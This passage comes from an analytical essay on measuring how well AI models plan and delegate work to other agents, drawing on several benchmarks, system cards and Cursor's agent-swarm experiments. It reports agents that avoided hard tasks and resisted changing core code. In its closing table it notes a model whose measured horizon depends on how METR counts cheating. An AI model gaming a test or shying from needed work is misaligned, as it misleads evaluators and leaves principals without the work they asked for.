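Some tasks are too easy to need a plan. Ding and colleagues wrote an ideal delegation plan for each of MS-Eval's 166 tasks and found that 77 needed no delegation, because one agent was already efficient enough. SwarmBench's paper review may not need a plan either, since the pool models scored between 57 and 69 alone and the planners between 51 and 81. The clearest sign that a project is too easy is that the naive splitter, or one executor given the whole brief, does almost as well as the human expert. The evaluator should drop such projects before testing any model, because a high average on them would not be evidence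 of good planning.

### Varying the cap

If evaluators test only one cap on subtask size, the score depends heavily on the cap they chose. Running the same projects at several caps shows how small the subtasks can get before the planner fails. Success rates should fall as the cap is lowered, because smaller subtasks mean more instructions, more handoffs and more pieces to fit together, and each executor understands less of the project.

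The figures below are invented. They show the success rates of four planners on projects the size of the booking system:

| Cap | Minimum number of subtasks | Human expert | Model P | Model Q | Naive splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 10 | 90% | 80% | 75% | 35% |
| 20 hours | 20 | 90% | 75% | 45% | 10% |
| 10 hours | 40 | 85% | 65% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 hours | 80 | 70% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
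| 2.5 hours | 160 | 50% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

At a cap of 40 hours the two models look almost the same, but they differ in the smallest executor with which they still succeed half the time. Interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale gives about 7 hours for model P and 22 hours for model Q. The human expert needs only a 2.5-hour executor, and the naive splitter never reaches 50% success.

Evaluators can compare these subtask sizes with the time horizons of existing executors. On the same logistic curve as before, an executor with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 82% of 7-hour subtasks on the first attempt, but only about 62% of 22-hour ones. Model P would therefore rely much less on checks and retries to run the project with real executors.

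The expert's results also show where the curve stops being informative, because some work can't be divided, however good the planner is. If the expert fails at a cap of one hour, a model's failure at that cap gives no information about its planning.

Twenty runs at each of five caps would take 40,000 executor-hours, which rules out using human executors to measure the whole curve. Model executors are most reliable on short subtasks, so the evaluator can start at the smallest cap where the expert succeeds and raise it until the tested model does too. Human executors are then needed only if the tested model still fails at the largest cap that model executors can handle.

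Even with 20 runs per cap, the results are noisy, and a planner with a true success rate of 50% could score 30% or 70% by chance. Fitting one S-shaped curve to the results from all the caps is therefore better than relying on the two points on either side of 50%.

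## Scoring decomposition, delegation and integration

The success rate from a test that supplies the executor doesn't show why the planner failed. The planner may have split projects badly, written poor instructions or accepted broken pieces, and a developer could fix some of these weaknesses much more easily than others.

Suppose the clinics' booking system fails its outcome test because the reminders arrive an hour early. The planner could have gone wrong at any stage:

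- Decomposition: the plan never settled on one time format for the whole system.
- Delegation: the planner chose a format but left it out of the instructions for the reminders.
- Integration: the instructions were right, but the executor used the wrong format and the planner accepted the piece.

The finished product is the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator needs every version of the plan, the exact text of each instruction, everything the executors returned and what the planner did next. Saving the state of the project at each handoff also helps, because the evaluator can then test a diagnosis. If the suspected fault is a missing time format, the evaluator can add it to the instructions, rerun the project from that point and check whether the reminders now arrive on time.

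One failure can count against several skills. For example, a planner might forget to specify the time format when delegating, then miss the mismatch when combining the results. A reasonable rule is to record every fault but attribute the failure to the earliest one that, if fixed, would have saved the project.

### Scoring a plan by reading it

Scoring decomposition takes the fewest resources when a judge reads the plan before anyone carries it out. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 models in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, which has 4,209 cases from 22 fields. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and real user requests, and had an AI model make many of them longer. One task was originally to work out what the beer on a restaurant table would cost. The longer version adds tax and service, any discounts, a three-way split and an itemised receipt.

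In 1,109 whole-plan cases, the model gets a request and a list of tools. It writes the complete plan at once, giving the tool, input and reason for each step. The model is told to assume every tool works, so the tools resemble reliable executors that can each do only one job. In 900 next-step cases, the model sees a partly finished task with the tools' outputs so far and predicts the next one, two or three actions. The other 2,200 cases add irrelevant tools, broken tools or tasks with no solution.

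An AI judge scores each answer, using a reference plan as one example of a valid solution. The correctness rate is the share of answers that the judge considers sound and free of errors. The plan grade runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so that a nearly correct plan scores higher than a hopeless one. The judge also marks which of six types of error the answer contains, and an answer can contain several. The table explains each type in terms of the booking system and shows how often it appeared in the whole plans of two OpenAI models.

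| Error | Example from the booking system | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | Planning a staff rota instead of patient bookings | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Incomplete plan | No subtask for the reminders | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Broken constraint | Using a payment provider that the clinics ruled out | 16.4% | 43.7% |
| Faulty logic | Building the calendar before the database it reads from | 6.3% | 36.4% |
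| Misused tool | Giving a tool the wrong kind of input | 2.3% | 15.2% |
| Invented facts or tools | Relying on an interface that doesn't exist | 3.8% | 9.3% |

The next table gives the main scores for the six commercial models, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column gives results on a separate set of 150 whole-plan cases, before and after the researchers added irrelevant tools.

| Model | Whole plans correct | Average grade | Next steps correct | With irrelevant tools |
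|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 0.91 | 77.4% | 77.3% → 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 0.89 | 80.1% | 77.2% → 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 0.86 | 77.3% | 79.3% → 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 0.81 | 69.2% | 61.3% → 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 0.69 | 66.6% | 53.3% → 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 0.62 | 57.6% | 26.7% → 21.4% |

The six open models got 8.4% to 22.5% of whole plans right, and 38.8% to 60.2% of next steps. Every model did better on next steps, and the gap was much larger for weak models than for strong ones. GPT-4o could often choose a sensible next action but rarely wrote a coherent complete plan.

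The two rates can't be compared directly. The lengthened tasks average about 12 steps. If GPT-5 got each step right 77.4% of the time, independently, it would get only about 5% of 12-step plans right, not the reported 74.5%. The judge's instructions explain much of the difference. The judge accepts a whole plan if it could solve the task, but counts any doubt about a next step as an error.

The researchers added two to ten irrelevant tools to each case. These sounded useful, such as one that fetches a company's logo when the request is for an analysis of its shares. GPT-5 lost 22 percentage points on whole plans but only about 7 on next steps, where most models barely changed. The judge counts any use of an irrelevant tool as an error, even if the plan would still have worked, so some of GPT-5's lost points may reflect waste instead of failure. In a test with executors, it would be clearer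 to report unnecessary subtasks separately, as the share of executor hours they used.

The unsolvable cases test whether a model notices that it can't plan yet. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%, respectively. A planner that fails to notice missing information might guess the clinics' cancellation policy and base 400 hours of work on that guess. An evaluator can test for this by leaving one essential fact out of the brief and counting how often the planner asks for it.

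### Why a good-looking plan can fail

Sun and colleagues also checked whether better plans gave better results. They used 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks for conversational agents, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. Three models wrote plans and carried them out. Gemini 3 Pro then compared each plan with hidden information about the solution and returned a grade, the error types and a written diagnosis, with orders not to reveal the solution itself. The models revised their plans and carried out the new versions. These were the results on τ²-bench:

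| Model | Plans judged correct | Average reward when run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Results improved for every model on both benchmarks, so the judge was detecting real faults. But on τ²-bench, the share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, while the reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. The judge's diagnosis may also have helped the models for reasons unrelated to planning skill, since the judge had access to the answer when writing it.

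If the average reward is roughly the share of tasks completed, the same figures give a minimum for how often the judge's verdict and the outcome disagreed. GPT-4o completed 56% of tasks, but only 35% of its first plans passed, so in at least 21% of all tasks it succeeded after the judge called its first plan wrong. In at least 14% of all tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed after the judge called its revised plan correct.

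The judgment of a plan may not match the outcome, because the agent can correct a bad plan as it works and a good plan can fail on facts that appear only during the work, such as a payment provider withdrawing its interface. The judge may also share the planner's mistaken assumptions. If both wrongly assume that the calendar stores universal time, neither will notice the error in the plan for the reminders.

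A reading score is therefore useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes a planner makes. It's a poor substitute for D, the chance that the plan is sound, which the evaluator can get only by running the project. The benchmark also covers only part of decomposition, because its tools have fixed functions and the model never has to decide how large a subtask should be or where to divide the work.

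### Choosing who does the work

The planner's choice of executor matters only if the executors differ, as they do in a pool of ordinary models. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this choice with 11 models from seven developers. Each model worked on tasks from GAIA, τ-bench (simulated customer service) and BFCL (sequences of function calls), and could do the work itself or hand a subtask to any of the other ten. The model given a subtask saw only the instruction it received.

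To score delegation choices, the researchers first measured how well every model did at each of seven skills, such as finding information or calculating, on a separate fifth of the tasks. When a model delegated, a rule-based program labelled the skill that model had mostly been using up to that point. The score is the share of delegations that went to the model with the best record on that skill. Choosing at random would score about 10%.

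Models that knew only the others' names scored 14.2%. When they could look up a profile of each model, the score rose to 29.5%. Three versions that also put descriptions of all the models in the prompt scored between 7.5% and 20.8%. The 29.5% comes from only 122 delegations, so the exact figure is uncertain.

None of this measurably changed how many tasks the models completed. On GAIA, they completed an average of 40.7% of tasks with names alone and 40.8% with profiles on request. The models seldom delegated, at most about 0.4 times per task on GAIA and almost never on τ-bench, so better choices had little effect on the outcome. An assessor would have needed both the outcomes and the delegation scores to see the difference in delegation skill and how little it affected task completion.

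Gao and colleagues also calculated how much the models could have gained from perfect delegation. The method has four steps:

1. Take each task that a model attempted knowing only the others' names.
2. Label the main skill that the task needed.
3. Assume that the model had handed over the whole task to whichever model had the best record on that skill.
4. Replace the model's actual result with that record.

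| Benchmark | Actual score | Score with perfect delegation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 27 points |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15 points |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31 points |

The gap is large mainly because the pool is uneven. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA and could have reached 80% by passing everything to a stronger model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% and had almost nothing to gain. The calculation doesn't involve splitting tasks or combining results, so it measures the benefit of having a better model do the whole job. This kind of gap would disappear if the executors were equally reliable.

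The calculation also assumes that nothing is lost when one model briefs another. If the chosen models reached only 70% of their recorded success rates, the gaps would shrink to 15, 6 and 19 points. The recorded rates are probably too high, because some of them rest on very few tasks. One of Claude Opus 4.7's rates comes from 9 successes in 11 tasks. If ten models each had a true success rate of 70% and tried 11 tasks, the highest recorded rate among them would typically be around 90%. However, giving different parts of a task to different specialists might improve results more than a single handover would.

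Planners may also favour executors from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, although this figure comes from 52 delegations. Evaluators who offer executors from several developers should count such choices, because a planner that prefers its own developer's models may score differently when the pool changes.

### Scoring the instructions

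Bad instructions cause errors even when every executor is reliable. Stojanovska and colleagues studied such instructions using questions that were easy to decompose, such as asking for the release years of five books. Most errors therefore had to come from the instructions, the searches or the handling of replies. The planner and executors were copies of the same model, but only the executors could search the web.

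An AI judge compared each first instruction about a book with the original request and marked any detail the planner had added. For books published before its training cutoff, GPT-5 stated what kind of work the title was in up to 98% of its instructions, and when it had to delegate everything, it was right 93% of the time. For newer books, it was right only 6% of the time. Asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it told the executor to find the release year of the song by Lord Huron. The executor replied 2015, which was correct for the song but did not answer the user's question about the novel.

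Raters should therefore score each instruction against the brief and the plan. They can mark every necessary detail as present, missing or wrong, and every added detail as supported or unsupported. In the booking system, "appointment times are in local time" would be an unsupported addition if the planner had never checked. Added details can also help. In the same study, naming the author of an older book helped an executor find the right one.

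Information also gets lost when executors report back to the planner. Executors often tried to open blocked web pages, but the planner saw only their final answers. On questions where agents met blocked pages, those working alone still got about 73% of the answers right, compared with 54% when planners had to delegate everything and 52% when they could choose whether to delegate. The affected questions differed between the setups, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty.

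Stojanovska and colleagues told executors to report every page they couldn't open. On recent GDP figures, GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73% to 64%. Better reporting helped only one of the two planners, so an evaluator can't assume that a planner will use the information it receives.

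The executors' reports are part of the contract that the evaluator writes, so the planner isn't at fault for problems the reports omit. To score the planner fairly, the evaluator can list the problems that the reports mention and count how many of them changed the planner's next step.

### Integration as the weakest skill

The AI judge that graded the planners' conduct in SwarmBench gave integration the lowest marks, and Gao and colleagues found that weaker planners struggled with it most. GPT-5.4 was the strongest and most consistent across all the skills, while Qwen3.5-397B was better at decomposition and delegation than at integration.

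The weak points also varied by task. Decomposition scores were lowest in mathematics, while paper review, root-cause analysis and the treasure hunt were harder to delegate. Integration scores dropped most on the survey article and the web search table.

Integration is the last step, which may explain part of its low score. If the planner split the work badly, nobody could combine the pieces well, and SwarmBench's fairly small executors often return poor pieces. The scores are also comparable across skills only if the judge is equally strict about each one. If it grades integration more harshly, the ranking partly reflects that difference in strictness.

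The both-supplied test avoids these problems because every planner receives the same correct pieces and the hidden outcome test determines the score. But it doesn't show whether a planner would notice a bad piece, which requires a different test.

### Planting errors for the planner to find

An evaluator can replace one executor's correct result with a faulty one and count how often the planner catches it. The plan is sound in this test, and only the planner can prevent the failure. In a different check, the evaluator plants a mistake in the plan to see whether the executors repair it.

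These are some results that an evaluator could plant in the booking system:

| Planted result | How the planner could catch it |
|---|---|
| The calendar stores local time, although the instructions asked for universal time | Reading the piece, or booking from another time zone |
| The payment link's report claims success, but the attached log shows a failed check | Comparing the report with the log |
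| Two executors describe different deadlines for cancelling an appointment | Comparing the reports and going back to the brief |
| The patient search returns the same sample data for every name | Running it with a new patient |

The faults should come from executors' real failed attempts where possible, because invented ones may be too obvious. A human expert with the same access as the planner should try to find them first. If the expert can't find a fault, the planner's failure to find it is not evidence of weak ability.

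The evaluator then continues the project twice from the same saved state, once with the fault and once without it. The clean runs are needed to count false alarms, since a planner that sends every piece back would catch every error. When two results conflict, a planner that picks one at random will be right half the time, so the evaluator should count a catch only if the planner looked for evidence. The evaluator should also record whether the planner identified the faulty piece and whether its repair worked, because a planner can notice a problem without fixing it.

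Suppose a planner catches the planted fault in 26 of 40 runs, or 65%. In the earlier example, executors completed each subtask 95% of the time and the planner retried until a result passed. If the planner accepted every correct result and caught real errors as often as planted ones, all 40 subtasks would be correct in about 48% of projects. But with only 40 runs, the true catch rate could be from about 50% to 78%, so the share of fully correct projects could be between 35% and 63%.

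Existing benchmarks have tests that resemble this one. *Agent Planning Benchmark* includes 300 cases in which a tool returns an error and a substitute is available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%, although another 46.3% of GPT-4o's responses used a different tool that the judge also accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. In these cases the model sees an error message, whereas a planted fault looks like finished work, so the planner has to notice it unprompted.

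The records from Stojanovska and colleagues show how planners handled errors that occurred naturally. On recent facts, planners openly disputed about 3% of the executors' answers, although roughly a third of the final answers were wrong. The answers they disputed were usually wrong, since they disputed only 0.2% of the correct ones. They also ordered the same work again for 8.6% of all answers and 8.8% of correct ones, so ordering a repeat had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was wrong.

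These were short factual questions, and a planner that couldn't search had little way to check the replies. A planner that can run the unfinished product might do better. The evaluator still needs clean runs, because counting repeat orders alone would have made these planners look more careful than they were.

### How far to trust AI judges

AI judges produce most of the scores for separate skills, and comparisons with other raters give mixed results. Stojanovska and colleagues found substantial agreement between one of their judges and three human annotators, but that judge had the narrow task of deciding whether two web searches were for the same thing.

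Agreement is weaker on broader questions. For DecisionBench, Gao and colleagues had two AI models read the same records and describe how good each of 11 models was at each skill. The correlation between the two judges' rankings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.78. Human ratings don't always provide a clear standard either, since the two people who rated plan-following also had low agreement.

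If the evaluator knows how often a judge is wrong, it can correct the score. Let a be the share of bad plans that the judge passes and b the share of good plans that it passes. Then

true share of good plans = (share passed − a) / (b − a)

The mathematics judge mentioned earlier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and 83.8% of right ones. If a judge with those error rates passed 60% of a model's plans, only about 53% of the plans would be good. These error rates don't apply to other judges. The mathematics judge would pass about a third of plans even if all were bad, so it could hardly have given GPT-4o its score of 19.5% on whole plans.

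To measure a and b, the evaluator needs plans whose quality is already known. The best source is projects that reliable executors have carried out several times, because the outcomes show which plans were good. Fifty good plans and fifty bad ones would be enough to detect a badly lenient judge, but not to compare two planners whose scores differ by a few points. The evaluator should also keep the judge's version fixed. Sun and colleagues warn that their main judge, a commercial model, can change whenever its provider updates it.

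A judge's answers are easier to check when the questions are narrow. A person can verify the answer to "Do the instructions for the reminders state the time format?" in a minute. A broad question such as "How good was the delegation?" encourages the judge to score on general impression, which may favor a fluent planner.

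## Checking whether planning skill rises with time horizon

An assessor could skip the planning test if planning skill always rose with the solo time horizon. There are three main hypotheses about whether it does.

### Three hypotheses

A single general skill may drive both planning skill and time horizon. A model that reasons more carefully and notices more of its own mistakes would write better code and also better instructions. Ranking models by planning would then give the same order as ranking them by execution.

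Models could instead get good at planning before they get good at execution. They learn from huge amounts of text, including design documents, and a planner acts much less often than its executors, so small errors have fewer chances to add up. Ngo expected models to write better plans than any human before they could reliably pursue a plan for several days.

Planning skill could instead lag behind time horizon, because developers train agents largely on short tasks that a program can check. Automatic tests show within minutes whether an agent has fixed a bug. A bad split of the clinics' booking system might not become apparent until the parts are integrated, so a good split is much harder to reward.

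Percentage scores can't settle this directly, because a planning test and an execution test are rarely equally difficult. It's better to compare growth. A model's planning horizon is the length of project it completes half the time with reliable executors supplied, and its execution horizon is the length it completes half the time with a good plan supplied. The hypotheses make different predictions about these two horizons, and about a crossed test that pairs planners and executors from different generations:

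| Hypothesis | Growth across generations | Crossed test |
|---|---|---|
| One general skill | Both horizons grow at the same rate | A newer planner and newer executors help about equally |
| Planning runs ahead | The planning horizon grows faster | A newer planner helps more |
| Planning lags | The execution horizon grows faster | Newer executors help more |

### Why some correlation is automatic

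An agent working alone has to plan its own work, so its METR time horizon partly reflects its planning skill. Planner scores would therefore correlate with time horizons even if planning and execution were unrelated skills.

The D × E × I model gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose integration never fails, so that solo success is D × E, and that log D and log E are independent across models with equal standard deviations. The correlation between log D and log (D × E) is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. If log D has half the standard deviation of log E, the correlation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Two unrelated skills could therefore produce a correlation of 0.7 between planner scores and horizons, so that result alone would not be strong evidence for one general skill. The automatic part of the correlation is probably smaller on METR's original suite of mostly short tasks, and will grow as METR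 adds longer and more open-ended ones.

Comparing executor-supplied scores with plan-supplied scores removes most of the problem, since the first depends on D and the second on E. Both also depend on integration (I), so if all three factors varied equally and independently, the two scores would still correlate at 0.5. Dividing each score by the both-supplied score removes I. But if the both-supplied score is too high by chance, the estimates of D and E will both be too low, which creates a new correlation. Using one batch of both-supplied runs to correct D and a separate batch to correct E prevents this.

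Newer models do better at almost everything, so any two skills will correlate across generations, even if they are otherwise unrelated. A fairer check is whether a model that executes unusually well for its release date also plans unusually well.

### Anthropic's tests of planners and subagents

The most informative published results from crossing planners with executors are in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The benchmark is an internal set of difficult search problems. The planner can't search the web itself and can only send instructions to executors, which search in parallel and report back.

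The table shows what happened when Anthropic changed one part of the system at a time. The last column gives the change in the odds of success (successes per failure), because differences in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%.

| Change | Score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 directs Haiku 4.5 executors instead of working alone | 74.8% → 87.0% | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.5 replaces Sonnet 4.5 as the planner, with Sonnet executors | 66.5% → 85.4% | 2.9 |
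| Opus 4.5 replaces Sonnet 4.5 as the executor, with an Opus planner | 85.4% → 92.3% | 2.0 |

The last two rows show the same swap in each role, and it helped more in the planner's role. According to Anthropic, Opus's advantage as a planner held for all three kinds of executor. That advantage also looks larger than the one Opus has when working alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, a public search benchmark, Opus alone scored 67.6% and Sonnet alone scored 60.4%, so Opus's odds of success were only 1.4 times Sonnet's.

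This is some evidence that the stronger model has a larger lead in planning than in execution, but the benchmark could also explain it. With Opus planning, Haiku executors scored 87.0% and the more capable Sonnet executors scored 85.4%. Searching from clear instructions may be so easy that a more capable executor helps little. The same models could show the opposite pattern on a benchmark where planning is easy and execution is hard.

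The 12-point gain from adding Haiku executors doesn't measure only planning either, because each executor has its own context window and the team can read much more than one agent can. On one SwarmBench task, a bigger computing budget by itself explained part of a similar gain.

For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the gain was much smaller. Anthropic reports that when Opus 4.6 directed executors and had no other tools, it scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-search questions, 2.8 points more than the best single agent. On DeepSearchQA, which asks for exhaustive lists of answers, the team scored 92.5% and the best single agent 91.3%.

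The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards don't show a trend in planning skill, because they use different benchmarks and the Opus 4.6 tests didn't compare planners. Opus 4.6 may have become good enough at planning its own work to gain little from a separate planner, but Anthropic had also improved the single agent's scaffold. The agent could now summarise its earlier work and continue for up to 10 million tokens, which gave it much of the reading capacity that a team provides.

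Anthropic continued this kind of testing with later models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports multi-agent tests that again include BrowseComp, and Anthropic also tested multi-agent orchestration in Claude Opus 5. Repeated results on one benchmark would be more useful than single results on several, if Anthropic kept the executors and token limits the same.

### Splitting the roles within one model

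*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model as both planner and executor on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for accounts, stock and other records. A single agent did each task alone, and then a planner and an executor shared it.

| Model | Single agent | Planner and executor | Cost per task |
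|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 74.8% | $0.56 → $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 78.8% | $1.22 → $1.41 |

Bechard and colleagues suggest that the stronger model had learned to do the planning step itself, so a separate planner mostly made up for weaknesses in the weaker model. If they are right, a model that scores well on its own does so partly because it plans well, as the general-skill hypothesis predicts.

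The averages only weakly support this. Each overall score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even Sonnet's gain of 2.1 points could be due to chance. The two models are also from the same generation, so the comparison is between a weaker and a stronger model rather than an older and a newer one.

Sonnet's score on ERPNext rose from 67.6% to 74.4%, a net gain of about 14 tasks. The pair succeeded on 24 tasks that the single agent had failed, so it must have failed about ten that the single agent had completed. Thirteen of the 24 came from templates that the researchers had labelled hard because they chain several dependent subtasks. The planner often used much of its budget exploring the system before writing its plan, and sometimes found facts that the single agent had missed, such as a field whose label contradicted its name in the database.

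A gain of 24 against a loss of ten is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it was the best of six results, from two models on three platforms. On GitLab, splitting the roles lowered Opus's score from 80.2% to 76.1%. Bechard and colleagues say most of their tasks take only a few calls to one platform, so there was little to plan.

A small gain from splitting planning from execution is also ambiguous. The model may already plan well without a separate planner, or it may plan badly with or without one. The plan-supplied test could distinguish these cases, because a good plan from someone else would help only a model that plans badly.

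### Cursor's two experiments

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has published accounts of two much longer projects. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor had hundreds of agents work on one project. When the agents had equal status and chose their own work, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners from executors and had the system build a web browser from scratch. The system wrote over a million lines of code in almost a week, although Lin acknowledged in a later post that the browser fell far short of polished software.

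Lin also reported that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the Codex model specifically for coding. This fits the expectation that planning will lag, if training on coding tasks improves execution but does little for planning.

The evidence is one sentence without scores, though, and GPT-5.2 is also the newer model. Lin praises it for following instructions, staying focused and finishing implementations, which are execution skills, so it may have been better in both roles. To rule out that one general skill explains performance in both, Cursor would have to show that the Codex model was the better executor, and Lin doesn't claim that.

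The second experiment came in July. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes having agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet, the original code or its tests. Cursor graded the results with a test suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents about the suite.

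Cursor ran four combinations of models on an old and a new version of its scaffold. With the new one, all four eventually passed the whole suite, so the final scores can't rank the planners. The costs differed greatly. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the full list:

| Planner | Executors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
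| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The first and third rows form a small crossed test in which two planners directed the same executors. Opus's planning cost about $930 and its executors $411. Fable's planning cost slightly less, which leaves over $1,300 for its executors, more than three times what Opus's executors cost. The database built under Fable had 9,908 lines of engine code, compared with 4,645 under Opus. Fable 5, which Lin had chosen as the more capable planner, therefore produced the more expensive project.

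The comparison shows that an evaluator can still record measures such as the executors' token use, the amount of rework and the size of the finished program once every planner reaches 100%. These results don't establish that Fable plans worse, because there was only one run of each combination, the longer program might be better in ways the suite didn't measure, and Cursor hadn't studied the finished code in depth.

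The scaffold mattered more than the choice of models. After four hours, runs with the new scaffold had passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and runs with the old one between 11% and 77%. In the old run with Grok 4.5, planners unaware of each other built three separate SQL packages, and the agents accumulated over 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours. The new scaffold had planners record decisions in shared documents, gave merge conflicts to a neutral agent and added several kinds of reviewer. Much of this is planning and integration work that a weaker scaffold would have left to the planner, so a good result doesn't show how well the planner would do without the scaffold's help.

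SQLite is also an unusually favourable project because its manual is a long, precise specification, the product is easy to check, and SQLite's public source code was probably in the models' training data. Cursor has a commercial interest, since Composer 2.5 is its own model. Lin says that Cursor would like to run every planner with every executor but hasn't done so.

Lin found agents reluctant to change core code even when the project needed it, which supports the idea that training can hold planning back. Lin attributes the reluctance to the agents having learned to work in existing codebases alongside people. Cursor solved the problem by telling agents explicitly that they could break things if they left an explanation. An agent fixing bugs in somebody else's code is right to be cautious, but a planner running a new project sometimes has to order a change that breaks everything built so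 far.

### Two planning abilities

Planning may not be one skill. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities in the answers of 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,040 questions about formal planning puzzles, divided equally into eight types. Some asked which actions were possible in a given situation or what an action would change. Others asked what could ever be reached, or which facts must become true on every route to the goal.

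The researchers used item response theory, a method from exam statistics that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. In the version that fitted best, a model needs two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question has a difficulty on each, b₁ and b₂:

p(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's logistic curve. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other, as with D and E. If a model's first ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 3 but its second falls short by 1, its chance of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.27, or about 26%. Raising the first margin from 3 to 5 increases this only to 27%. If the formula added the margins instead, the chance would be 88% with the original margins.

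Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers what is possible now and what each action changes. For the booking system, this would include knowing what a cancelled appointment does to the calendar. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers what can be reached and what every route must pass through. This would include noticing that the payment link can't work before the database exists, whatever order the rest of the work is done in.

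Only operational reasoning improved with scale. In the Qwen3.5 models, the fitted effect of model size, on a logarithmic scale, was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Having the models reason step by step raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and slightly lowered structural enumeration. Prompting the models explicitly about reachability and necessary steps didn't help consistently.

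The researchers also found that Qwen3.5-27B was much better at using a list of reachable situations than at creating one. It answered 57% of one type of reachability question correctly with step-by-step reasoning, and 70% when the researchers gave it a complete and correct list. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it answered 35% correctly, mostly because it translated the puzzle into code incorrectly.

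If structural enumeration is close to what a planner needs for decomposition, these results support the hypothesis that planning lags. That link is uncertain because the puzzles have fixed rules and a complete list of possible actions, and they don't involve writing instructions or judging somebody else's work. Larger models also aren't the same as later generations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that much larger commercial models might behave differently. Adding the second ability improved prediction only a little, from 84.7% to 86.1% of held-out answers predicted correctly.

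On the study's hardest type of question, models got 3% right when they had to produce an answer and 63% when they only had to judge whether a proposed answer was true. Guessing would score about 50% on the second format, so the higher score reflects little extra knowledge. Evaluators of planning should therefore have models write plans, because asking them to approve or reject plans could make weak planners look competent.

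### Training a planner separately

Researchers can also deliberately improve planning without changing the executors. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* trains a planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the project produces a correct result. The planner first splits the task without any information about the executors. It then receives a summary, with model names omitted, of how well the available models suit each subtask, and decides whether one model should do it or several should vote, debate or review each other's work.

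Training in two stages helps to identify which decision caused a failure. The researchers can keep one split of the task fixed, try several ways of carrying it out and reward the best. Rewarding only the final answer wouldn't show whether the split or the way of carrying it out was at fault. The researchers report that the trained planner remained effective with a completely new set of executors and no further training.

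Earlier systems trained planners on final answers alone. According to *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, even a small model trained this way can make a fixed set of strong executors perform better together than any of them does alone. A small model with a short solo time horizon could therefore run a team that outperforms much stronger models working alone. To show clearly that planning skill had improved separately from solo ability, researchers would also have to test the planner alone before and after training and find little change in its score.

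These planners mostly learn from tasks with quick, checkable results, such as mathematics, code and multi-step questions, so they don't show that anyone can cheaply train a model to plan a project of several months. But their existence means that any relationship between planning and horizon in today's general models could stop holding if a developer started training for delegation. An assessor should ask whether the developer has done this before using results from earlier models to predict a new one's planning skill.

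### Pairing planner results with METR horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol have both a METR horizon and some published evidence of how they perform when directing other agents:

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | Evidence as a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 h 49 min (interval 1 h 49 min to over 20 h) | 12.2 points better with Haiku executors than alone |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h (interval 5.3 to 66 h) | 2.8 points better with executors than the best single agent |
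| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h, depending on how METR counts cheating | Runaway spirals in Cursor's scaffold |

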